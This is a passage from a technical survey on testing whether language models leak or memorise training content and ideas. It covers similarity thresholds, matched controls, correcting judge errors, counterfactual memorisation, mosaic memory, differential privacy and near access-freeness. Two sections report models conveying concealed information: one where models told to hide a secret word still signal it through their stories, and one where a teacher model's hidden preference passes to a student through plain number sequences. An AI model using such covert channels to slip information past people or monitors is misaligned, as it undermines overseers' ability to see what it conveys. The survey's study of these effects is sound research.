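Barbero and colleagues set the 0.95 threshold by hand after looking at random samples, and they acknowledge that the measured amount of memorisation depends on this choice. The tenfold figure also depends on it, because it is the ratio of the number of outputs above one threshold to the number above another, and neither count is known to be right.

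The team also didn't use a control model to find out how many outputs would pass the threshold without training on the fine-tuning data. The closest they came was prompting OLMo 2 13B with only the beginning-of-text token. The average best similarity was then 0.857, compared with 0.892 with the full chat markers. This difference shows that the chat markers steer the model towards text resembling its fine-tuning data. How much that data contributed remains unknown, because the same fine-tuned model produced both sets of outputs.

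Searching for the nearest example also makes chance matches more likely. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0.95 against each training example that had no influence on it. If those chances were independent, the output would have about a 61% chance of passing the threshold against at least one of 939,000 such examples. Elementary maths problems are especially prone to chance matches because a simple question, such as how some friends shared a pizza, can be asked in only so many ways.

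Cooper and colleagues show how to set a threshold without relying on anyone's judgement of a few samples. The tester collects control texts that resemble the candidates but can't have been in the training data, and puts them through exactly the same procedure. For a candidate text with score s and N controls, the tester computes

p = (1 + number of controls that score s or higher) / (N + 1).

If 3 of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 4/100. A tester who accepts only candidates with p of 5% or less will wrongly accept a comparable text from outside the training data at most 5% of the time. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be, since 99 controls cannot give a p below 1%.

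The controls can expose flaws in a procedure that looks convincing. One published method treats a sentence as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then made the same model produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Because the method also works on text the model could not have memorised, its success with the Gretzky quotation is not evidence of memorisation, though Llama 2 may well have memorised it.

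Cooper and colleagues developed the test for exact and nearly exact matches, but it could also be used with embedding similarity. For example, Barbero's team could have matched OLMo's outputs against a comparable collection of problems from outside its training data and checked how often the best score passed 0.95. Such controls are difficult to find, though. A search for matching words can establish fairly well that a passage is new to the model, but an apparently new maths problem may be an old one with different names.

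#### When exact copying falls and similarity rises

A hand-set threshold can also mislead in studies of methods that prevent memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* describes a method that steers a model by altering its internal state during generation, but only at points where that state suggests the model may be reciting. In its test on Pythia 2.8B, weak steering cut the share of exact copies from 0.535 to 0.248, while the share of close but inexact outputs rose from 0.307 to 0.356. The paper calls the second share its semantic-only proxy, and counts an output as close if its embedding similarity to the original is above 0.8.

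The rest of the data makes it doubtful that this shows recitation turning into paraphrase. The exact and semantic groups together shrank from 84.2% of outputs to 60.4%, so fewer outputs stayed close to the training text in any form. Average similarity dropped from 0.913 to 0.785. A single changed word can move an output from the exact group to the semantic one. After weak steering, more than half of the four-item sequences in the outputs still occurred in the originals, so many of the "semantic" matches were probably near-copies.

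Stronger steering also lowered the proxy, to 0.299 at three times the strength and 0.198 at thirty times. In a separate test on the same model, which counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as approximate reproduction, steering reduced the share of approximate but inexact matches from 42.2% to 34.1%.

The paper warns that the proxy can't separate leaks from legitimate similarity, and it calls for a dedicated test that accounts for what the model was exposed to. The result still shows that a lower rate of exact copying can occur alongside more outputs that resemble the training text without matching it.

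The paper's threshold of 0.8 isn't comparable with Barbero's 0.95 either, because the two studies used different embedding models. Similarity scores are distributed differently in each model, so a threshold chosen for one may be too strict or too loose for another.

### Entailment, questions, judges and experts

Embedding similarity compresses two whole texts into one number. The alternatives below work with individual content units, and so can say what matched. CopyBench, a test of copying from fiction, scores plot events in a similar way. They make different mistakes:

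| Scorer | Typical false match | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Two texts with the same topic or template | A method applied to a new subject |
| Textual entailment | A content unit so general that many texts imply it | Content scattered over several sentences |
| Question answering | The reader knew the answer already | Content that nobody asked about |
| Model judge | A shared topic taken for a shared idea | An equivalent argument in unfamiliar terms |
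| Human expert | A resemblance seen only with hindsight | An overlooked detail in a long output |

**Textual entailment** holds between two texts when the first, if true, makes the second true as well. Researchers train models to recognise it. In a leakage test, the first text is the output of the model being tested, and the second is the content unit, written as a statement. For example, in the Varnholm logbook entry, Marta Lind ordered a second clock that gained time in the cold. An output in which she ordered one that *lost* time would get a high embedding similarity, since only one word has changed, but an entailment model should reject it because it contradicts the entry.

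The same strictness is a problem when the shared content is an idea. The advice to pair a sensor that reads low in the cold with one that reads high doesn't imply anything about clocks or Marta Lind. To detect the shared method, the tester has to restate the content unit more generally, such as "two instruments with opposite temperature errors can correct each other". The advice entails that statement, but so do many engineering textbooks. The result therefore depends heavily on how the tester words the content unit.

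**Question answering** turns the source into a list of questions, such as "What had the frost done to the oil?" A reader, usually another language model, tries to answer them from the output alone. If the output says that the cold had made the lubricant stiff, the reader can answer correctly even though no important word matches. But a reader could also guess that frost thickens oil without seeing either text. To prevent this, testers can ask every question once without the output and keep only the questions the reader gets wrong. They would keep "How many seconds did the clock lose?" but probably not the question about the oil.

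**A model judge** receives the content unit, the output and an instruction to decide whether one expresses the other. It is the most flexible of the automatic scorers, since the instruction can be written for a fact, a plot or the key step of a proof. The decision can depend heavily on which model is the judge. In the steering study, two judges rated the quality of 150 answers to maths problems before and after moderate steering, on a scale from 1 to 10. One judge's average fell by 0.15 and the other's rose by 0.12, while the share of correct final answers fell from 59.3% to 54.3%. The judges were rating quality, but there is no reason to expect them to agree better on shared content, which is harder to judge.

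A judge can also miss information in a text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), a model judge detected 8.2% of the private facts about users that had influenced a chatbot's routine answers, while a reader trained on that chatbot's outputs detected 14.0% at the same false-alarm rate.

Human experts are still the best judges of whether two proofs share an idea or only a subject, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Hindsight can also bias them, because someone who has just read a colleague's unpublished notes will easily see those notes in a chatbot's answer. Showing the experts several possible sources, without telling them which one the model trained on, helps reduce this bias.

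### How a judge's errors distort a low leakage rate

Even a good judge can give a badly wrong leakage rate when leaks are rare, because there are so many innocent outputs for it to misjudge. Two quantities describe its errors. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it flags an output that does express the content unit. Specificity, q₀, is the probability that it passes an output that doesn't. If the true rate of matching outputs is θ, the judge will on average report

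p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. The first term counts correct flags, and the second counts false ones.

Take an invented judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would be respectable for a difficult reading task:

| True share of matching outputs | Share the judge reports | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
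| 0% | 5.0% | All |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

The judge in the table would report a match in one out of twenty outputs from a model that never expressed the content. If the true rate is 1%, the judge reports almost six times that. If it is 50%, the judge reports slightly too little, because the matches it misses outnumber its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, there is a true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, and below which the judge reports too much. For this judge, that rate is 33%. Leakage rates are usually far lower, so the typical error is to overstate them.

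If the tester knows q₀ and q₁, the error can be undone by solving the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the second row of the table, this formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or exactly 1%. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test. The tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from examples that people have labelled, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

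That uncertainty is a serious problem when leakage rates are low. If the tester estimates the specificity at 96% when it is really 95%, the corrected leakage rate is 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If the estimate is 94%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, the tester needs about 1,800 human-labelled examples that don't express the content.

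The labelled examples also have to resemble the outputs being judged. If the content unit is a step in a proof, a judge will easily reject an output about football as a match, but it is much more likely to wrongly flag a different proof of the same theorem. If the labelled set consists mostly of easy cases, it will overstate the judge's specificity on the outputs that matter, and the correction will remove too few false alarms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such a mismatch can severely bias the corrected figure when the judge is weak, because the correction then divides by a small number.

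All of this concerns only the share of outputs that express the content. Even a perfectly corrected rate of 1% would include outputs in which the model reached the content without the source.

### The guessing test

The scorers described so far check whether an output states particular content. A guessing test measures whether a reader can use the output to pick the secret out of a set of options more often than chance. With two options, a reader with no information is right half the time. Chance provides the baseline, so nobody has to choose a similarity threshold.

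Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, used the test to study stories. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to say which one belonged to a given word. No story contained its secret word, but readers identified the right story well above half the time for five of the seven models:

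| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% |

Some of the stories hint clearly at the secret word. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder version of the test, the reader had up to 20 guesses and no list of words to choose from. It named the word in 14 of 30 trials with Opus and 1 of 30 with GPT-5.4.

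Accuracy far below 50% also shows that a story is related to the secret, but in a way that leads readers to choose the other text. Holtzman and West deliberately caused this by telling models to avoid every theme associated with the secret word. Readers of GPT-5.4's stories then chose correctly only 8.8% of the time. When asked to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. A reader who expected avoidance could reverse the choice and usually be right.

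When told to hide its secret word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. But it set the story hiding "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. No entailment model would detect a lighthouse in that story, but someone who had read the others could work out the secret from the missing lighthouse.

Two checks make the results more credible. Holtzman and West showed every pair of stories in both orders, so that a reader who always picked the first story would score exactly 50%. This was necessary because some readers strongly preferred whichever story came first, with DeepSeek choosing it 76% of the time. They also ran the test on one-line jokes, where models tended to repeat the same stock joke regardless of the secret. Accuracy was between 46% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing when the text contains no information about the secret.

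The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. Each model's percentage comes from about 420 choices, but those choices are repeated comparisons among 15 stories, one for each secret word. The significance tests treat the choices as independent, although one revealing story affects 56 of them. The effect recurred with two other sets of words, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. With words drawn at random from a list of common nouns, accuracy for the four most readable models fell to between 60% and 70%.

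The secrets in this experiment were in the prompt, not in the model's weights. The experiment shows that a model can convey a concept without naming it and that a reader can detect this, but not that models leak concepts from their training data in the same way. A single word at the top of a short prompt influences a story far more than one document among billions influences a trained model.

The test could be adapted to training data. A researcher could train one model on each of several comparable sources, ask all the models the same questions, and have a reader match the answers to the sources. If the sources are an unpublished geometry proof and a diary, the reader can match any answer about geometry to the proof, so the test measures only topic. The alternatives to the proof should be other plausible proofs of the same theorem. Even then, a reader would pick the right proof too often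 if most models would give that proof without training on it.

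## Telling a leaked idea from an independently derived one

A good scorer can show that a chatbot's answer contains a researcher's idea, but not that the chatbot got it from the researcher. That depends on the third condition for memorisation, which is that the model would have been clearly less likely to express the idea without the source in its training data. Nobody can observe the same model with and without the source, so researchers train extra models or compare the idea with similar ideas that the model can't have seen.

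### Training with and without the source

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, express the comparison as a formula. For a document x in a dataset D,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S].

S is a random subset of D, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model predicts x, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues set M to token accuracy, the share of tokens in x that the model's top guess gets right. If models trained on x get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 35%, mem(x) is 0.55.

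The averages require many models, but the same models can be used for every document. For each of three datasets, the team trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. In a collection of news articles, a text in all capitals scored 0.65, a report about a suspended school student scored 0.28, and a computer-generated notice about stock options scored 0.04. The dataset held many near-identical notices about other companies, so models could predict this one without having seen it. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them.

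Token accuracy depends on wording, so a test for ideas needs a different measure. Let r(A(S), c) be the share of the model's answers to a fixed set of questions that express the content unit c. The formula becomes

mem(x, c) = E[r(A(S), c) | x ∈ S] − E[r(A(S), c) | x ∉ S].

Zhang and colleagues partly address this problem with counterfactual influence, which measures how training on one text changes a model's predictions on another. In an invented example, models trained on the Varnholm logbook might mention the forty-second loss in 40% of their answers, and models trained without it in none, for a score of 0.40. For an obvious proof by induction, also invented, the two rates might be 90% and 85%, for a score of 0.05.

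The subtraction also removes part of a model judge's error. If the judge has the same error rates on both groups of models, its false alarms cancel out, and the reported difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the judge in the earlier example, that factor is 0.85, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as 17.

Training 400 versions of a commercial chatbot is impractical, but *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, one trained with x and one without, can give an unbiased estimate if each document has an even chance of being included. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many such pairs, but the estimate from one pair can still be wrong because two training runs also differ by chance. Sampling more answers from the same two models doesn't remove that difference.

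### Which documents to remove

Zhang's formula removes one document at a time, but an idea may occur in several. Suppose ten documents carry the same idea and each model trains on a random quarter of the data. Of the models trained without a given document, only 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, were also trained without the other nine. If any one of the ten is enough to teach the idea, each document's score will be at most 0.075, even if the ten documents are the only source of the idea.

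The choice of what to remove determines which question the comparison answers:

| Documents removed | Question answered |
|---|---|
| One document | Did this copy make a difference? |
| The source and everything derived from it | Did the idea come from this source? |
| Every document that carries the idea | Can the model reach the idea without having read it? |

Testing for a leak requires removing the source and everything derived from it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) defines this kind of removal for copyright, using a graph with an arrow from each work to every work that stems from it. A function called scrub deletes the chosen work and everything its arrows point to.

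Drawing the graph requires knowing where each document came from, which its text may not reveal. *soft contamination*, a paper about test questions that turn up in training data, points out that documents can have the same content because of independent reinvention. Suppose a researcher's notes contain a proof that another mathematician has also published. A tester who removes both the notes and the published paper may credit the notes with an idea that the model could have learned from the paper. If the tester instead leaves in a colleague's summary of the notes, they may wrongly conclude that the notes had no effect.

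Ordinary office work can produce several differently worded copies of the same confidential idea. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes a team working on a confidential project. One person asks a chatbot to improve an email summary, another to rewrite some slides, and a third to help with talking points. The prompts all differ, so filters that remove repeated text from training data would miss them. Deleting one conversation would leave the others in place.

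#### Mosaic memory

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies add to memorisation. They generated passages of 100 tokens and tossed a coin for each. On heads, they put the passage and several altered copies into a model's training data, and on tails they left them all out. They then used membership inference to see how well the model's probabilities separated the two groups of original passages. By repeating the experiment with exact copies, they could express the effect of one altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one:

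| Altered copy | Effect, as a fraction of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Blocks shuffled until 10% of token pairs are out of order | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase written by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover four small models, and the other rows come from GPT-Neo 1.3B alone. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced had more effect than one exact copy. Suppose the training data contains an original and ten such copies, each with 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy. If the effects add up, removing the original takes away only about 13% of the total, since 1/(1 + 10 × 0.65) is 0.13. The control model, trained without the original, would behave much like the model trained with it, and the tester might wrongly conclude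 that the original made no difference.

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues looked at passages that occur 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. The researchers chose these passages because they were repeated so often, so the figures don't describe typical text, and a secret shared by one small team would have far fewer copies.

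Paraphrases had much less effect than lightly edited copies, and their effect grew with the number of words they shared with the original. Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones had more effect (0.43) than any paraphrase, even though the replacements damaged the passage's meaning. Shilov and colleagues conclude that these models mostly memorise wording, not meaning. But their test measured only the probability of the original wording. A model could learn an idea from a paraphrase without the original sentences becoming any more probable, and the test would not detect it. The team also cautions that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

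There is some evidence that a translation acts more like a second copy of the original as models become more capable. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German and compared their gradients, which give the direction in which training on a document would change a model's weights. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike. The experiment didn't test whether models express the documents' content afterwards, but its results make it riskier for a tester building a control model to search for copies by matching words, which would miss translations.

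### Matched controls

If training a control model is too expensive, the tester can use a single model and compare texts from its training data with control texts from outside that data, as Cooper and colleagues do to set their thresholds. The control texts should match the texts under test in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score.

Cooper and colleagues define a calibrated memorisation rate as the share of training texts that score above a threshold minus the share of controls that do. With thresholds that only about 0.1% of controls would pass, the rate was 1.06% for ten-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones, even though the model completes the shorter suffixes more often. Content units probably behave similarly. A model will express a vague unit such as "use induction" more often than a detailed one, but also more often when it has not been trained on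 the source.

A control published after a model was trained can still contain older material that the model has seen. Cooper and colleagues matched *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which the same author published after the model's training. The newer novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen, so they removed the quotations before setting the threshold. A contaminated control usually raises the threshold, which makes the test miss memorisation rather than falsely report it. A control idea that seems new would have the same effect if somebody had already published it.

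Some texts have no close match. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester has to settle for other mysteries, and Cooper and colleagues recommend stating that limitation. Unpublished research has the same problem, because a researcher with one proof of a theorem is unlikely to have a second, equally natural proof that was never given to the chatbot.

### An invented experiment

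Testers can avoid the matching problem by writing the ideas themselves and randomly choosing which ones to plant in the training data, as several studies have done with facts.

A tester makes up 200 ideas, plants 100 chosen at random in a model's training data and keeps the other 100 as controls. The tester then asks the model one question about each idea. The model reveals 31 of the planted ideas and 4 of the controls, a difference of 27 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

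0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100),

or about 17 to 37 points. Planting the ideas clearly made the model more likely to reveal them.

Suppose the model reveals a particular idea, and someone has to decide whether it was planted. A planted idea has a 31% chance of being revealed and a control has a 4% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.31/0.04, or about 7.8. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the idea was in the training data, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 0.86:1, or a probability of 46%.

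Even if the idea was in the training data, the model might have reached it anyway. If planting an idea never makes a model less likely to reveal it, about 4 of the 31 planted ideas would have come up without being planted. The last column of this table allows for that:

| Chance beforehand that the idea was in the data | Chance after the model reveals it | Chance that the source made the difference |
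|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6% |
| 10% | 46% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 77% |

So an experiment can show beyond reasonable doubt that a model leaks ideas on average and still leave any single case undecided. The likelihood ratio is also less certain than the difference, because it depends heavily on four controls. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 21, so the 46% could be anywhere from 24% to 70%. If the model doesn't reveal the idea, the tester learns little, because the 10% falls only to about 7%.

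More matching details would strengthen a single case. Three independent content units, each with a likelihood ratio of 7.8, would raise the probability of a leak from 10% to 98%. But the steps of a proof are rarely independent, because a model that finds the first step by itself is more likely to find the next.

#### Good ideas are easier to rediscover

Made-up ideas may be a poor guide to real ones. An arbitrary invented idea has no particular merit, so a model will seldom produce it by chance, whereas a model can find a good research idea, like the natural proof by induction, independently. If the model would reach such an idea 40% of the time without the source, and training on the source again added 27 points, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.67/0.40, or about 1.7. The 10% prior would rise to only 16%. A tester who used the 4% rate from the made-up ideas would overstate the likelihood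 ratio more than fourfold.

A better experiment would use real unpublished ideas, with their authors' consent, and choose at random which ones to include in the training data. It would have to be repeated for each new model.

Real complaints also aren't a random sample, because researchers are most likely to complain when they see their own idea in a model's answers. Suppose 1,000 researchers discuss their ideas with a chatbot whose provider trains on none of the conversations. If a later model produces each idea 4% of the time, about 40 researchers could see their own idea in its answers. The test that Cooper and colleagues propose doesn't solve this problem, because it limits the false-positive rate for each text tested, not the number of false positives across many texts.

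### Differential privacy

A provider could also try to prevent leaks by limiting how much any one source can influence the model. Differential privacy makes this limit precise. As Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, set out the definition, it concerns two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record. With the usual symbols, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every event E,

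P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ,

and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection, and training procedures usually achieve them by adding random noise.

The differential privacy guarantee suits ideas well because it holds for any event E, including "the model gives this idea when asked". It therefore covers paraphrases and translations without anyone having to score them. Suppose a model trained without a researcher's notes would give the idea 0.1% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model trained on the notes would give it at most 0.27% of the time.

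But the guarantee applies to individual records, and a secret can occur in many of them. If ten records contain the idea, the factor e^ε applies ten times, which at ε = 1 gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and offers no real protection. A provider could count all of one user's conversations as a single record, but this wouldn't help the team in Ntumba's example, whose members each used the chatbot separately.

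Cohen proves that differential privacy can protect users against unwittingly copying protected works, but only if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it stems from any given work. Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one for pre-training is hopeless. Because the proof also has to cover every protected work at once, a user's risk of copying can be up to about e^ε × N times the risk if the model had no access to the copied work, where N is the number of protected works in the data. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, that factor is about 30 million. For this reason, Cohen calls the result mostly of theoretical interest, but expects that further assumptions could improve it greatly.

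The requirement would be even harder to meet for ideas, because a provider would have to find all the records that contain the same secret, however it is worded, and merge them or keep only one.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a different guarantee, which limits what a model outputs, not what it stores. For each protected work C, they take a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

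p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

The same limit then applies to the total probability of all outputs substantially similar to C. A model that was not trained on a particular novel has almost no chance of generating a page of it, so even 1,000 times that chance is tiny.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then combine the two models, giving each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose half of each model's outputs are a text that only that model has memorised. The combined model never outputs either text, because the model that hasn't memorised it gives it a probability of zero.

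The guarantee is far weaker for ideas, because a safe model may have a fair chance of producing them. If the safe model produces an idea 4% of the time and k is 3, the protected model may produce it 32% of the time. In the earlier catalyst example, a safe model would name the right design half the time by guessing. With k = 1, the protected model could name it every time, which would leak the laboratory's whole result. Vyas and colleagues don't claim to prevent this, since their concern is copyright. They point out that leaking a few bits can seriously violate privacy without infringing copyright.

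#### Critics and replies

Near access-freeness doesn't always prevent verbatim copying either. Cohen constructs a training procedure that stores every work in a table under a description of its ideas. When the method of Vyas and colleagues combines two models trained this way, a user who enters only the ideas of a work gets back its exact text, if no other work in the data has the same ideas. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because k can differ from prompt to prompt, and for this prompt it is too large to limit copying. In another construction, k is the same for every prompt and can be very small, but a user can still recover the whole dataset with many prompts. Cohen built both examples to break the definition, and accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

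Cohen reports a legal objection from other critics, Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. They argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The same reasoning applies to the earlier stolen memo case, where the control model must not have seen any copy of the memo.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that both guarantees are too strict for copyright because they limit the influence of ideas, facts and fair quotations, which the law lets people use. They argue that the guarantees are also too lenient, since a model that never sees a protected work may still learn its wording from another document that copied it. Cohen agrees with both points but denies wanting to reduce copyright to privacy, and argues that a guarantee can still be useful if it is too strict, but not if it is too lenient. The golden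 dataset is meant to fix the leniency. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author and leaving out each group together, though they expect this to work only approximately.

Someone protecting an unpublished idea wants to limit its influence, so they have no reason to mind the strictness. The leniency is a much bigger problem, because an idea can spread to other documents even if no one copies a sentence.

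### When no document contains the idea

Two kinds of experiment strain the definition of memorisation, because what the model learns isn't stated in any document it trained on.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city labelled only with a code. The model could then identify the city as Paris, and use this to answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

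Removing one distance would barely change the model's answer, because the others still point to Paris, but removing them all would leave it unable to identify the city. Under the working definition, the model has therefore memorised the fact if the whole set of distances counts as the source. If the distances came from a company's confidential delivery records, telling a stranger the city would also be a leak. But a tester who searched the data for documents stating the fact would find none to remove. Differential privacy also handles this case poorly, because the secret is spread over many records.

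*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), is harder to classify. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to over 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect, so the change depended on which teacher produced the numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

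The student's answer meets all three conditions, since it expresses the preference, the prompt didn't supply that preference, and the answer would have been much less likely without the teacher's numbers. But nobody could infer a preference for owls from those numbers. To handle such cases, the definition must also require the source to state the content or allow a reader to infer it. The distances to Paris meet that requirement because anyone with a map could work out the city from them. A preference for owls is also far simpler than a proof, and the experiments don't show that a detailed idea could pass between models in this way.

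## Facts and personal details planted in training data

A model may be able to recite a text but not answer questions about it, or the reverse. Several teams have studied this by planting invented facts in training data and testing for them in two ways. In a recitation test, they give the model the start of the planted text and check whether it continues in the same words. In a question test, they ask for one of the facts in new words. Because the facts are invented, a model that never saw the text could give most of them only by luck. It is therefore much less likely to work them out independently than it is to work out a proof.

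### Invented events in five styles

To make planted text that reads like ordinary web pages, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events with made-up people and places and write a fact sheet for each. GPT-4o then used each fact sheet to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and wrote questions about each document. The team also asked GPT-4o each question without the document, to find those a reader could guess. Their multiple-choice tests used only the questions it failed to answer.

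The resulting dataset, FictionalQA, can be divided in several ways, depending on what the tester wants to hold out:

| Split | What the model trains on | What the team held out |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Most documents about every event | One document in each style for every event |
| Style | Four styles for every event | All documents in the fifth style |
| Event | All documents about two-thirds of the events | Everything about the other third |
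| Fact sheet | The fact sheets for two-thirds of the events | The other fact sheets |

The team then trained open models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. After many passes through the fiction, the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of the training documents word for word. They almost never did so for held-out documents, which confirms that that text had not been in their training data.

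Learning the facts took less training than memorising the documents. Within about 500 training steps, fewer than five passes through the documents, the models got better at four-option questions about the events, while even the strongest were still far from memorising every document's ending. Larger models improved more, and a model trained on the web text alone didn't improve. When the team raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to start reciting the training documents without a period in which they also got better at predicting held-out ones.

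Surprisingly, models memorised the fact sheets almost at once but improved least on the questions, although a fact sheet states each fact more plainly than a news story does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that models learn facts better from varied wording. However, repetition confounds the comparison, because there are far fewer fact sheets than documents and the models therefore went through them many more times.

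The event split exposed a bigger problem, because models trained on two-thirds of the events improved almost as much on questions about the other third, whose facts were not in their training data. Much of the improvement therefore can't come from knowing particular facts. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented answers tend to look like, or the events may overlap more than the team intended. Counterfactual memorisation compares results from training with and without the source. By that measure, only the small gap between the two groups of questions would be attributed to the documents.

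### Biographies planted during pre-training

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used much stronger controls in *HUBBLE*. They pre-trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained only on web text, and the other trained on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. A random draw decided whether each inserted text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A tester can therefore compare a model's results on a planted biography with its results on similar biographies left out of its data, and with the results of the paired model, which trained on none of them. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, of which the insertions made up less than 0.1%.

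#### How often and how late

More copies led to more memorisation, but the number needed depended on the test. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the passage a measurably higher probability. Exact recitation began only at 16 copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and larger models memorised from fewer copies.

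Memorisation also depended on when the model saw the planted texts. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models that saw them during only part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model that saw them throughout. Tests during training showed that memorisation rose while the copies kept coming and faded once they stopped.

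One test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a news headline. The team added one randomly chosen sentence from each pair to the training data, then checked which version the model gave a higher probability. Models began to give the inserted version a higher probability after as few as four copies. This is evidence that they had memorised wording rather than content, because a model that had learned only the headline's meaning would have done so about half the time.

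#### Asking with less and less help

The biographies tested content more directly. Each followed a template that gave an invented person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. The testers gave the model all the text before a missing detail, only the name and nationality, or only the name, then asked for the detail. The model either wrote the answer or chose it from a list, usually of ten options.

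With the most surrounding text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time after just 16 copies. With only the name, it did much worse. The results also varied by type of detail:

- **Email addresses** came out with high accuracy however the testers asked.
- **Random identifiers** came out when the model had all the preceding text. Given only the name, it wrote a generic sentence instead.
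- **Nationalities** were often easy to infer. Even models that had never seen the biographies could sometimes give the right nationality from the name, so a correct answer here is weak evidence of a leak.

Testing only the identifiers would suggest that the model can recite biographies but can't answer questions about them, whereas testing only the email addresses would suggest that the two abilities go together.

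#### Many wordings of the same biography

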